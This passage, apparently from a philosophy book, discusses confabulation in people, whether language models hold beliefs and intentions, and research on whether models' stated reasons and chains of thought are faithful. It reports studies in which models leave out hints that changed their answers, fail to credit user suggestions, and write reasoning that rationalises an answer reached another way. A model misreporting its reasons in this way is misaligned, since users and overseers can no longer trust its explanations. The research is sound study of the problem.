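How researchers question people makes a large difference. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with faces, but for some choices a trained interviewer guided participants in describing how they had chosen. For those choices, participants detected 80% of the swaps. The interviews may have worked partly by giving people more time to memorise the chosen face. Also, noticing a swap shows that someone knows *which* face she chose, which is easier than knowing *why* she chose it.

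### When a patient agrees with the analyst

Psychoanalysts often explain people's behaviour by unconscious wishes. Suppose a woman says she missed her sister's wedding because she mixed up the dates. Her analyst suggests that she stayed away because she was angry with her sister, and after some weeks she agrees. Wittgenstein thought that this kind of agreement shows that the explanation gives a reason. A psychoanalytic explanation was supposed to succeed only if the patient accepted it, a condition that explanations in physics don't have to meet.

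Sigmund Freud knew that a patient might accept an interpretation just to please the analyst. In 1917 he answered that an interpretation helps a patient overcome her conflicts only if it tallies with something real in her. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum, in *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984), called this the Tally Argument. If only true interpretations produced lasting cures, a patient's lasting cure would be good evidence for the interpretation she had accepted. But people also recover without treatment, or with therapists who tell them something different. A patient could therefore recover after accepting a false interpretation, and Freud's argument does not rule out that she accepted it because of suggestion.

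Freud later wrote that a patient's "yes" to an interpretation is worth little unless she then produces new memories that fit it. Grünbaum replied that an analyst can influence those memories too, by showing interest in some things the patient says and ignoring others. Patients tend to produce the kind of memories their own analyst's theory predicts.

Jürgen Habermas and Paul Ricoeur defended psychoanalysis as a hermeneutic practice, a way of interpreting a life rather than a science of causes. For Habermas, an interpretation succeeds when the patient recognises herself in it and can carry on her own story with its help, so her agreement is the final test. Grünbaum objected that analysts also make a causal claim, that a repressed wish produced the symptom. He cited Nisbett and Wilson to argue that patients have no special access to such causes.

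Grünbaum's objection is hard to avoid as long as the analyst claims to explain why the woman missed the wedding. If defenders of the hermeneutic view give up that claim, two analysts could tell her incompatible stories and she could recognise herself in either. Her agreement might then suggest that a story helps her, but it wouldn't show that the story was true.

Agreement can confirm an interpretation when it leads to something the analyst didn't know and other people can check. For example, the woman might remember writing a furious letter to her sister a week before the wedding, and her sister might still have it. Without such evidence, Moran's distinction helps show what her agreement is worth. If she only accepts the analyst's conclusion, she adds nothing to his evidence. But she may now be able to say that her sister treated her badly and that she is angry about it. We should normally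 believe her about her present anger, but what she says is much weaker evidence that anger kept her away from the wedding, because the sessions may have made her angry.

### What kind of mistake confabulation is

Causalists can say that someone who confabulates is wrong about a cause. The split-brain patient said he had pointed to the shovel because of the chicken shed, but the snowy scene made him point to it.

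The stockings are a slightly different case. Position may have caused the shopper to pick the pair on the right, but she didn't think that being on the right counted in its favour, so it wasn't her reason. She may have had no reason to prefer that pair. If so, she was mistaken to think she had one, and the interviewer encouraged the mistake by asking about her reason as though she did.

If people are often poor judges of what caused their behaviour, causalists can't rely only on Amelie's account of her reasons. They also need other evidence, such as when she booked her ticket.

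Confabulation is more awkward for non-causalists who follow Wittgenstein. They hold that the reason someone sincerely gives is normally her reason, so they have to treat confabulation as an exception, like self-deception, and find the mistake in the wider pattern of what she says and does. This is easy with the swapped faces, because the participant had pointed to the other photograph a moment earlier, and with the split-brain patient, because we know what was shown to each half of his brain.

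But nothing a single shopper said or did shows that she was wrong about why she chose her stockings. To find that out, we have to look at all 52 shoppers, or ask what she would have chosen if someone had rearranged the table. If she would have picked whichever pair was on the right, we have good grounds for saying that sheerness didn't decide her choice. A causalist would use the same test to find out what caused it.

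A non-causalist could instead say that sheerness really was her reason, because it was what she saw in the stockings, and that the pair's position separately explains why she chose that one. Sandis's distinction between a person's own reason and the reason why an event occurred would allow this. The view is consistent, but the interviewer had asked why she chose that pair rather than another, and on this view her own reason doesn't explain that.

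Participants and observers give the same explanations, as we should expect if people describe themselves by the same general rules they use for everyone else. Those who think that attributions only describe behaviour may welcome this finding. However, the participants' reports about intelligence closely matched the real effects, so explanations based on those rules can still correctly identify what influenced a judgment.

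Interpretivists can treat a person's explanation as one more piece of behaviour to fit in with the rest. Charity gives them a reason to believe her, but they can reject her explanation if that makes better sense of everything else she does. Her explanation may also change what she does later. Some researchers have reported that people who accept a swapped picture go on to prefer it, although Grassi and colleagues suspect these people had changed their minds or forgotten their first choice. If a woman who praised the dark hair in the wrong photograph now regularly picks dark-haired faces, an interpreter should say that she likes dark hair, even though that wasn't why she made her first choice.

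## Whether language models have beliefs and intentions that explain what they do

When someone asks a language model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Canberra", it is natural to say it believes Canberra is the capital. If it does, the belief might explain the answer, as expecting rain explains why someone takes an umbrella. If it doesn't, talk of its beliefs is only a handy way to describe what it tends to write. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) reports that some people credit models with human-like capacities while others see shallow pattern matching, and traces the dispute to deeper disagreements about language and cognition.

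Most positions in this debate began as views about people. Interpretivists judge whether a model has beliefs by what it writes and does, while representationalists look inside it for states that have content and guide its output. Deflationists think we shouldn't attribute beliefs to it, because it only predicts text or plays a character.

### New names and the interpretivist case

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, begin by making the best case they can for the opposing view, bibliotechnism, which holds that a language model passes on what people have written, like a library or a photocopier. A photocopied biography of Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare because the biographer did, and the photocopier needs no beliefs or intentions. Models also write sentences that nobody has written before, but this doesn't refute bibliotechnism.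 A simple program that swapped the names in existing sentences could produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is new and false but still means something because its words and structure come from human writing.

Invented names are harder for bibliotechnists to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to pick a real historical person, make up an unrelated name, and give true facts about the person under that name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", a French revolutionary who joined the Committee of Public Safety and was executed. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. If nobody had called him that before, the model can't have copied the connection from its training text. On a standard theory, anyone who introduces a name must intend it for a particular person or thing. If the model had such an intention, it is easy to explain how the name refers to Robespierre.

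A bibliotechnist could say that the name gets its reference from the intentions of the user who asked for it. Lederman and Mahowald answer that the name would still refer to Robespierre if a random process had happened to generate the same request. Readers' understanding of the name doesn't seem to be enough to give it its reference either. If frogs evolved to croak before rain with a sound like "rain", English speakers could learn about the weather from the croak, but it still wouldn't be a word.

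These answers rely on intuitions that a bibliotechnist may not share. She can also deny that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone and say that readers just work out who fits the description. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with this response and claim only that invented names are some evidence that models have beliefs and intentions.

Lederman and Mahowald's broader argument doesn't depend on names. For interpretivists, a model has beliefs, desires and intentions only if these explain its behaviour well. To test whether they do, Lederman and Mahowald ask whether the explanation is accurate, whether it makes predictions in many situations that we can specify independently, and whether those predictions are easy to work out. "The apple fell because it wanted to" is easy to apply but explains as little as the doctor's "dormitive virtue".

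Suppose we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history and ask what Lu is like. It may write that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. Its training data and internal numbers could in principle explain these answers, but nobody could work them out that way. We can make most of the same predictions at once by assuming that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history. Attributing beliefs can even help us predict errors. If the model makes up the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can expect it to put Lu's office in Cambridge. But if it constantly contradicted itself about Lu, our hypothesis about what it believes would fail, and if it did so on every topic, interpretivists would conclude that it had no beliefs.

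Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue in *Going Whole Hog* (2025) that models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions, according to Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026). We credit people with beliefs on this basis without first settling on a theory of belief. A deflationist will reply that a model only prints text that we can use as an answer, so the argument assumes what she denies, that the model answers questions at all.

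Ned Block's imaginary machine, which looks up every reply in a table of stored conversations, could do well on all these behavioural tests. Anyone who thinks that machine has no beliefs will want to know how a language model produces its answers before deciding whether the model has beliefs.

### Reading the board from inside the network

Researchers can record and change everything that happens inside a language model, which gives representationalists an opportunity they have never had with people. A model turns each piece of text it processes into a long list of numbers and updates the list layer by layer. These temporary numbers are called activations. David Chalmers (2025) coined the term "propositional interpretability" for describing a system's workings in terms of beliefs, desires and other propositional attitudes. He hopes this project will eventually produce a running log of what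 a system believes and wants.

The main tool so far is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. To look for a representation of truth, they give the model many true and false sentences and record its activations at one layer. They then train the probe to classify each recording as true or false, and test it on recordings from new sentences. The probe receives only the activations, so if it classifies the new recordings well, the activations must carry information about which sentences are true.

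Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They gave it neither the rules nor a picture of the board, but it learned to predict legal moves. They then trained probes that classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%.

This doesn't yet show that the model used a representation of the board, because the activations might have recorded only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned to work out the board from that list. So the researchers edited the activations to represent a different board. The model's predictions changed to fit, even when this meant predicting moves that were illegal on the real board. This dependence test is strong evidence that the model's predictions relied on that internal state.

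The Othello model also differs from Block's machine. Othello has four possible first moves, and the researchers trained the model only on games that began with three of them. It did equally well on games that began with the fourth, which it couldn't have done by looking them up. Other researchers have suggested that the model chooses its moves from the board using thousands of narrow rules. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that this may make its behaviour less like a mind's, since we expect a mind to use a few general principles in pursuit of a goal.

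They conclude that language models represent the world, but leave open whether the models have beliefs. Almost every theory of belief also requires some tendency to act on what one represents. A model could represent a game board without wanting to win, or wanting anything else.

### The search for a truth direction

Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein (2024) proposed four conditions that an internal state should meet before we call it a belief. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, summarise them:

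- **Accuracy:** such states should mostly be true, and their truth should help to explain the system's successes.
- **Coherence:** they should fit together, so that a system that represents a statement as true represents its denial as false.
- **Uniformity:** they should work in the same way on different subjects.
- **Use:** the system should typically rely on them in producing its output.

Much of the research looks for a "truth direction". We can treat a list of activations as the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions. A truth direction is a line through this space with true statements towards one end and false ones towards the other.

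Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023) trained probes that did well on affirmative statements, but Levinstein and Herrmann showed that such probes failed on negated ones. Later work by Lennart Bürger and colleagues suggests why. They found two directions, a general one that tracks truth in both kinds of sentence, and another whose relation to truth reverses when the sentence contains a negation. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this could mislead a probe. Suppose that the second direction has twice the effect of the first. A probe that learns only from affirmative sentences will then give it twice the weight:

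| Sentence | True? | General direction | Reversing direction | Probe's score (general + 2 × reversing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | +1 | +2 | +5 |
| Paris is in Spain | No | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Paris is not in Spain | Yes | +1 | −2 | −3 |
| Paris is not in France | No | −1 | +2 | +3 |

If positive scores mean "true", the probe classifies both affirmative sentences correctly and both negated ones incorrectly. A probe trained on all four could classify them all correctly using the general direction alone. The researchers may therefore have measured along the wrong direction, so the failure on negation doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of truth.

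The evidence for accuracy and uniformity is now fairly good. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2024) found a clear separation between true and false statements in sufficiently large models, and Bürger's general direction also works on topics the probe wasn't trained on. But the probe may be detecting something that only overlaps with truth, such as what experts widely believe, since the two coincide in most collections of true and false sentences. To separate them, researchers would need sentences on which expert opinion has been wrong.

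Use is the condition that matters most for explanation. A thermometer on the wall may track the temperature of a room perfectly, but it doesn't explain why the heating came on unless it is connected to the boiler. Similarly, a model might have an accurate and coherent record of what is true, but if the record made no difference to what the model wrote, it would be a poor explanation of why the model answered "Canberra". Even a genuine belief explains an answer only if the model used it in producing the answer, just as a reason that a person has explains an action only if the person acted on it.

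There is some evidence that models use their internal record of truth. In an AITEC Philosophy Podcast interview, *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams describes experiments in which researchers push a model's activations towards the "false" region. The model then responds as if it believed that Paris isn't the capital of France. Goldstein and Levinstein still think it is unclear whether models have beliefs in the representationalist's sense. The experiments show that the record *can* change the output, but Herrmann and Levinstein ask whether the model typically relies on it. When nobody interferes, the model might get "Canberra" from the association between "capital" and "Australia", without using the record.

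### Planning a rhyme

Davidson's primary reason includes a favourable attitude as well as a belief, and much human action also involves intentions. Roughly, a belief is meant to fit the world, while an intention is meant to change it. Williams's example is the difference between believing that there is beer in the fridge and intending to put some there.

The best-known evidence for something like an intention comes from a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic. Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added a line ending "like a starving rabbit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) explains that representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the model began the second line, which suggests that it didn't wait until the end of the line to look for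 a rhyme. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "a powerful habit" instead.

The intervention changed the words leading up to the rhyme in the new line as well as the rhyme itself. This suggests that the model wrote "starving" because it was working towards the rhyme "rabbit", which is a better explanation than the fact that "starving" is a likely word in English. Elizabeth Anscombe similarly explained a man's arm movements by saying that he was pumping water. A stray comma can also happen to change a model's answer, but the representation of "rabbit" has a content that makes sense of the words before it.

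The researchers traced how the representations influence each other by using a simplified replacement for parts of the network, so their account of the steps may be wrong where the replacement differs from the network. One couplet also doesn't show how common planning is. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) looked for it in several families of models. Probes found information about the coming rhyme at the line break in all the Qwen3 models tested, which have up to 32 billion adjustable numbers, and in Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion. But patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes, showed that the models relied throughout on the last word of the first line and not on the information at the line break. Probes alone would have suggested that these models plan their rhymes as Claude seems to.

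Planning also appears in ordinary prose. A model about to write "accountant" has to write "an" before it, not "a". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found representations of the coming noun in Qwen-3 models that helped them choose the right article, and changing them changed how likely the right article was. On another task, models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out the coming word but still failed to choose correctly between "is" and "are" before it. The study also found that the representation of a planned word seems to be simply a representation of that word, the same one the model uses when it isn't planning. So if it counts as an intention, that is because of what it does before the word appears, not because of its content alone.

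Williams has compared such states with human intentions more systematically. According to the abstract on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams*, he surveys five properties that philosophers associate with intentions, tests two kinds of internal state against them and reaches a mixed result. One kind is the output feature, which raises the probability of a particular word, as the representation of "rabbit" does. The other is the function vector. If a prompt gives a few examples of a task, such as pairing words with their opposites, the model forms a state that represents the task and makes it carry the task out. Friedman and Duede describe what Williams found for each property:

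| Property of intentions | What it means | Evidence in language models |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function | The state's job is to bring about what it represents | Plausibly present in both kinds of state |
| Distance in time | It can concern an outcome some way off | Present for at least ten pieces of text ahead; more distant outcomes are uncertain |
| Abstraction | Different outcomes can satisfy it | Present |
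| Commitment | It is stable, settles the question and resists reconsideration | Doubtful, because rival words go on influencing the output |
| Planning | It works together with other intentions in a larger plan | Partial, because the states constrain one another only loosely |

The doubt about commitment comes from the couplets. A model that seems to have settled on "hat" as the final word of a line often writes a line that would also suit "cat", and its representation of "cat" helps to shape the line. Williams thinks this is unlike human intention. Friedman and Duede reply that people often keep a second plan open too. A woman can intend to drive home through the town centre while staying in a lane that also lets her reach the ring road.

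The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that the model is committed to "hat". The driver will leave her route if she hears of an accident ahead, but not for every small inconvenience. Researchers could test whether the model is similar by making "cat" slightly more suitable after the model has settled on "hat", and seeing how much more suitable "cat" must be before the model switches. In the interview, Williams doubts that we should expect a clear yes or no, since intentions may be defined by a cluster of features that a state can have to different degrees.

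There is less internal evidence about desires, although the behaviour of programs that write software is some evidence that they have them. Such a program may break a task into steps, write code, run tests and revise its plan when the tests fail. It seems natural to say that it believes the code has an error and wants to meet the user's request. Goldstein and Levinstein raise three difficulties: the goal comes from the user, the program starts each session without memory of earlier ones, and its training may have given it a patchwork of tendencies instead of a coherent set of goals. The first seems the least serious, because an employee can adopt her employer's goal and really want to achieve it. The patchwork is more serious, because "it wants to satisfy the user" predicts little if small changes in the request bring out different tendencies.

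### Text prediction and role play

Deflationists think explanations like these credit the model with too much. Its developers trained it to predict the next piece of text, so we can explain what it writes by saying that such text was likely given its training data. But this doesn't explain how the model makes its predictions. As Goldstein and Levinstein point out, a model that has to predict a physics textbook may do better if it represents some physics. The Othello model was trained only to predict moves, and it did so by representing the board.

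*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two more careful arguments. One is that models' abilities aren't robust. If a pupil passes her own teacher's arithmetic tests but can only guess when someone else sets them, we suspect she has memorised the answers. Similarly, if a model solves a problem and then fails when someone slightly rewords it, we have less reason to think it understood the problem.

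They answer that a failure can have other causes. Models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", but a model may receive that word as "str", "aw" and "berry", so it has no direct access to the letters. People fail in odd ways too. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, even though they know it was Noah's. We don't conclude from this that they have no beliefs about the story.

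This reply works as long as we can check the alternative cause. If spelling the word out letter by letter fixes the counting, that supports the explanation about how the model receives text. Without such a check, a defender could excuse every failure, just as we could explain whatever the man did with his umbrella by adding another odd desire.

The other deflationist argument, from causal history, is that a model writes as if it had beliefs because it learned from people who had them, so its writing is no sign that it has any of its own. Grzankowski and colleagues think neither argument is decisive. They propose attributing beliefs and desires to models unless we find a reason not to, and taking more care with states such as conscious experience. A model's history does weaken one kind of evidence, since a model that writes "I believe in free speech" may only be repeating a common sentence.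 But we can't learn from its history what is going on inside the model now, and children also learn to talk about beliefs from people who have them.

In "Role Play with Large Language Models" (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggest seeing a chatbot as playing a character. An actor who swears revenge on stage doesn't intend to kill anyone. They give the example of twenty questions, where a person picks an object at the start, but a chatbot that claims to have picked one may not have settled on anything. If we regenerate its final answer several times, it may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier replies.

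The example shows that acting as if one has made a choice isn't the same as having made one. Interpretivists can agree, because they also take into account what would have happened if we had asked again. But the example doesn't show that models never settle on anything before they write it, and the experiment with "rabbit" shows that at least one model sometimes does. Researchers can investigate in the same way whether a chatbot has an object in mind during the game.

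### Believing and accepting

Friedman and Duede object that the kind of internal evidence researchers now collect can't distinguish believing something from accepting it for a purpose. A barrister may accept that her client is innocent while she defends him, whatever she privately believes. What she accepts guides what she says in court, fits with her other statements and applies to every part of the case. Acceptance like hers could meet most of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for belief without being a belief.

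Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by changing the circumstances. A belief should respond to evidence and stay much the same across situations, while acceptance depends on what is at stake. To test whether a barrister believes in her client, we can see whether she would trust him with her savings. With a model, we could change the evidence and keep the practical stakes fixed, then do the reverse. Friedman and Duede think that current probes are too crude for this, and that researchers should start by studying behaviour across many kinds of conversation.

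They compare this with research on weakly electric fish, which produce electric fields to find their way in the dark. Scientists had mapped how the fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. They didn't realise that prey produce signals in a small area until they watched the fish hunt, and this led them to a filtering mechanism they had missed. Researchers who study only a model's activations could likewise miss a mechanism because they don't know which behaviour to look for.

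A study by Jiayi Geng and colleagues (2025) illustrates the method. They asked models for their opinions, for example on whether to ban single-use plastics, and gave them related choices, such as between disposable and reusable cutlery. The models then read about the subject or debated it, and answered again. Both their stated opinions and their choices shifted. Friedman and Duede point out that we can report these shifts, and use them to predict what models will do, without deciding whether models have beliefs.

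Friedman and Duede's argument is about which evidence to collect first. It doesn't commit them to interpretivism, because they make no claim about what having a belief consists in. A representationalist can accept the argument by recording a model's activations in each of the situations they recommend. Suppose we tell a model to defend a client whom the evidence shows to be guilty. If it writes that he is innocent while its activations still represent "he is guilty" as true, and that representation guides what it does after the trial, we would have good reason to say that it accepted his innocence without believing it. The activations would be important evidence because the model would say the same thing in court whether or not it believed he was innocent.

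The objection is a good reason to want more evidence, but it doesn't show that beliefs consist in patterns of behaviour. If a model behaved coherently in every situation but researchers could find no internal state corresponding to any particular belief, interpretivists and representationalists would still disagree about whether the model had beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein expect representationalists to find the question easier to settle, because we have complete access to models' internals and less behavioural evidence about them than we have about people.

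### Whose beliefs they would be

If a language model's output expresses beliefs, it is unclear whose beliefs they are, a question we rarely have to ask about people. The same network can defend a tax in one conversation, attack it in another and write a dialogue between both sides in a third. The beliefs might belong to the network, to whatever exists during a single conversation, or to the character whose words the network produces.

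The network is the most stable candidate, because its trained numbers usually stay the same from one conversation to the next. But if we attribute every opinion it can express to the network, it believes almost everything. If we attribute only what it relies on in every role it plays, such as that Paris is in France, it has many beliefs about geography and perhaps none about the tax.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider treating each conversation as a separate agent. One agent plays chess and wants to win, while another writes poems and has no interest in chess. This would explain why a model's goals seem to change so much between conversations, but not why its opinions can change within one conversation for no apparent reason. They also consider the opposite idea, that one stable desire, such as to please the user, explains all the variation. If so, what the model writes often differs from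 what it believes.

Another problem is that a language model may represent a character's beliefs without holding them itself. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that a model can infer from a text what sort of person probably wrote it, including that person's beliefs and goals, and that this representation shapes what the model writes next. If the text so far is by someone who thinks the Earth is flat, the model will continue as that person would. Researchers who find a state inside the model with the content "the Earth is flat" may have found what it represents the writer as believing. A novelist also has to represent her characters' beliefs, and we don't attribute those beliefs to her.

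Yet a character's beliefs can help explain what a model writes. For example, a model may write that ships never vanish over the horizon because it is playing a character who thinks the Earth is flat. We could test this explanation by changing the model's representation of the character. A causalist should say that this representation is the cause, since a fictional person can't cause anything. The distinction matters less once a model can act. If a model playing a ruthless executive has access to a real bank account, any transfer it makes will move real money, whether or not anyone really wanted that.

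Suppose a user says she thinks the capital of Australia is Sydney, and the model agrees. If each conversation has its own agent, this one may now believe that Sydney is the capital. If a single agent wants to please users, it may still believe that the capital is Canberra. Researchers could check whether the activations still represent "Canberra is the capital" as true, and whether the model names Canberra when the user asks it to book her a flight to the capital. If both happen, the model probably still believes that the capital is Canberra. It would be harder to tell whether the network wants to please her or is playing an assistant who does, because in either case the model would agree with her about Sydney and might book the right flight.

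## What a language model's account of its own reasons is worth

Suppose a user tells a model that she thinks the capital of Australia is Sydney, and the model agrees. If she asks whether her suggestion influenced its answer, the model might reply that it answered from its own knowledge. The studies of stockings and swapped photographs suggest that a false account like this can sound as good as a true one. But a model, unlike a shopper, won't remember the first time, so researchers can ask it the same question again without the suggestion.

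Zhou and colleagues did this four times for each question. When the model agreed with a suggestion, they counted the suggestion as influential if the model rarely gave that answer without it, and as non-influential if the model usually gave it anyway. Suppose one user suggests Canberra, another suggests Sydney, and the model agrees with each. Without a suggestion, it answers "Canberra" every time, so only the suggestion of Sydney changed its answer.

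A suggestion that influences a model's answer can also improve it. One set of questions included 121 that Qwen3-8B, a small model, usually got wrong on its own. It got 93 of them right when the prompt suggested the correct answer.

Zhou and colleagues told each model to end its answer with a line naming any supplied information that the answer depended on, or saying "none". Because a model can omit a suggestion that was influential or credit one that wasn't, they scored models by balanced accuracy, the average of how often a model credits influential suggestions and how often it correctly leaves the others uncredited. GPT-5.5 credited 55% of influential suggestions and left 77% of the others uncredited, so it scored 0.66. A model that always wrote "none" would score 0.50, the same as guessing.

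They tested eleven commercial models on 1,708 questions. The table shows six of them, and Qwen3-8B before and after the training described below:

| Model | Credited influential suggestions | Credited non-influential suggestions | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
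| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 6% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 68% | 10% | 0.79 |

Nine of the eleven commercial models credited only 1–31% of the suggestions that had influenced them, and none scored above 0.66. GPT-5 mini credited far more, but it credited suggestions that had made no difference almost as often, so a user who is credited learns very little about whether her suggestion mattered.

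Wrong suggestions rarely changed these models' answers. Even on questions about common misconceptions, at most 12% did. A model that writes "none" to report that no suggestion influenced it is therefore usually right, but mainly because such influence is rare. It would usually have written "none" even if a suggestion had changed its answer.

### Training a model to report influence

Zhou and colleagues then trained several small models to report influence correctly. They took a model's own answers, used the four repeats to find which suggestions had influenced them, and corrected only the final line. On a separate test of 105 questions, this training raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy from 0.49 to 0.86.

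A model could do fairly well here by crediting the user whenever it agrees with her. This rule scores 0.76–0.89, because models seldom adopt a wrong answer unless someone suggests it. But the user can already see that the model agrees with her. A harder test uses only the answers that agree with the suggestion, where the rule does no better than chance. On those answers, training raised Qwen3-8B from 0.49 to 0.77. Training on shuffled labels left the model at chance over all answers, so the model trained on the real labels had learned more than how to write the line. Explaining the rule to the untrained model hardly helped.

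It is less clear how the trained model knows. It may have learned which kinds of question it tends to get wrong and inferred that a suggestion probably mattered on those. Someone else who knew its record could make the same inference, much as the observers in Nisbett and Wilson's job application study guessed what had influenced the participants. Zhou and colleagues claim only that the reports became more accurate, not that the model introspects. The model's learning was also narrow in some ways. A version trained only on users' suggestions got worse at reporting the influence of search results, falling from 0.72 to 0.53, because it had learned to credit either the user or nothing.

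The test also can't settle cases with two sufficient reasons, as when either friend would have been enough to get Amelie to Chicago. If the model would have said "Canberra" anyway, the test counts the user's suggestion as having no influence, even if the model actually took its answer from the user. A model trained on these labels learns to report whether it would have answered differently. A user who wants independent support for her opinion needs to know this, but it doesn't meet Davidson's challenge. To find out which of two sufficient reasons the model acted on, we would have to trace how it produced this particular answer.

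### Hints that models leave out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and call it faithful if it matches what produced the answer. They began testing whether chains of thought are faithful well before Zhou and colleagues studied final answers.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an early experiment by Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023). Turpin's team arranged multiple-choice options in the prompt so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Like the shoppers who chose the stockings on the right, the models never mentioned position, and their chains of thought gave reasons for whichever answer they had picked.

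Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models trained to reason at length. They put hints in the questions, for example by stating an answer, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test with twelve models that anyone can download, and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. How a model was made mattered more than its size. A keyword search found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. But a model can mention a hint in its reasoning without representing that the hint changed its answer.

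Zhou and colleagues found a similar gap after training a model to acknowledge influence in its reasoning. Balanced accuracy was 0.74 in the reasoning but stayed at 0.50 in the final line of the answer, so the improvement didn't help readers who see only the answer.

Asking a model directly whether it noticed a hint doesn't establish whether the hint influenced its answer. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) found that eleven models mentioned a hint without prompting in 20.7% of trials. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that the models had seen the hints and chosen not to report them. But the follow-up question came in the same conversation, so a model could have answered it by rereading the original question and finding the hint then. A model can also notice a hint without being influenced by it.

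Telling models in advance to report hints made them mention every one, but they also appeared to report hints in 68.2% of trials that had none. Some of these reports may be miscounts, because Mehta detected acknowledgements by searching for words such as "hint" and "notice", and a response such as "I notice no hints" might have counted as one.

In all these experiments the researchers plant a cue, so they can only find influences they thought of. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work by Iván Arcuschin and colleagues that needs no cue. They ask a model whether one thing is greater than another, then ask again with the two reversed. Some models answer "yes" both times and give reasons each time. This suggests that something other than the comparison, perhaps a tendency to say yes, produced at least one of the answers.

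People and models both give reasons that would make sense to anyone but leave out something that helped produce the answer. People who confabulate are sincere, but it is unclear whether a model that doesn't mention a hint it used is sincere, or whether the word applies to models at all. Researchers have much better evidence about models, because they can ask the same model a question again after editing its reasoning or activations. Even so, repeating a question shows only what a model tends to answer. A model picks its words partly at random, so what happened on one occasion may differ from what usually happens.

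### When the reasoning produces the answer

*CASE* (2026) distinguishes two ways a language model could reach an answer. The model may use its chain of thought to get from the question to the answer, or it may answer directly from the question and write reasoning that has no effect on the answer. Researchers can test which is happening by changing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes.

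Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether a model's written reasoning steps determine its answer. They used questions that a small model, Gemma-2-9B-IT, had answered correctly in several steps. They altered one step, for example by changing a 2 to a 7, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue from there. If the model still reached the right answer, they concluded that the written step had not determined the answer.

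| Questions | Model's usual accuracy | Wrong answers after an altered step |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The harder the questions were for the model, the more often a mistake in the reasoning led to a wrong answer. Jia and Mu altered the three sets differently, changing numbers in the mathematics questions and inserting false statements in the others. But when they changed numbers in harder arithmetic problems, the model went wrong 64.5% of the time. A model is more likely to make a mistake on a hard problem anyway, though the wrong continuations also reused more of the inserted words than the right ones did.

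Other studies have had similar results. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), recent work found that the chain of thought influences the answer more when the problem takes more computation and when developers have trained the model to reason. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. It also cites research on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer.

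A model that answers correctly after one of its steps is altered may still depend on the rest of its chain. If someone changes a 2 to a 7 in my sums and I carry on with the 2, I have ignored that line, but I may still need the lines I write next. Jia and Mu's experiment shows most clearly that the model often doesn't depend on an individual step when the problem is easy. Their results come from small models. In one that had learned from a larger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, fewer of the errors reached the final answer.

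Even when the answer does depend on the reasoning, the reasoning can leave out why the model gave that answer. Barez and colleagues describe an example from Jack Lindsey's earlier work, in which a model received a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation with a cosine of 0.8, which led to 4. Researchers traced its activations and found that it had worked backwards from the hint to get the 0.8.

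This is a problem for the definition of faithfulness that *CASE* adopts from earlier work, under which the question should affect the answer only through the reasoning. A chain could meet that condition even if it never mentioned a hint that shaped every step, as long as the steps then produced the answer. Similarly, the corrupt Chancellor might write a careful memo about childhood obesity and act on its conclusion, even though she wrote it only to help her husband's company.

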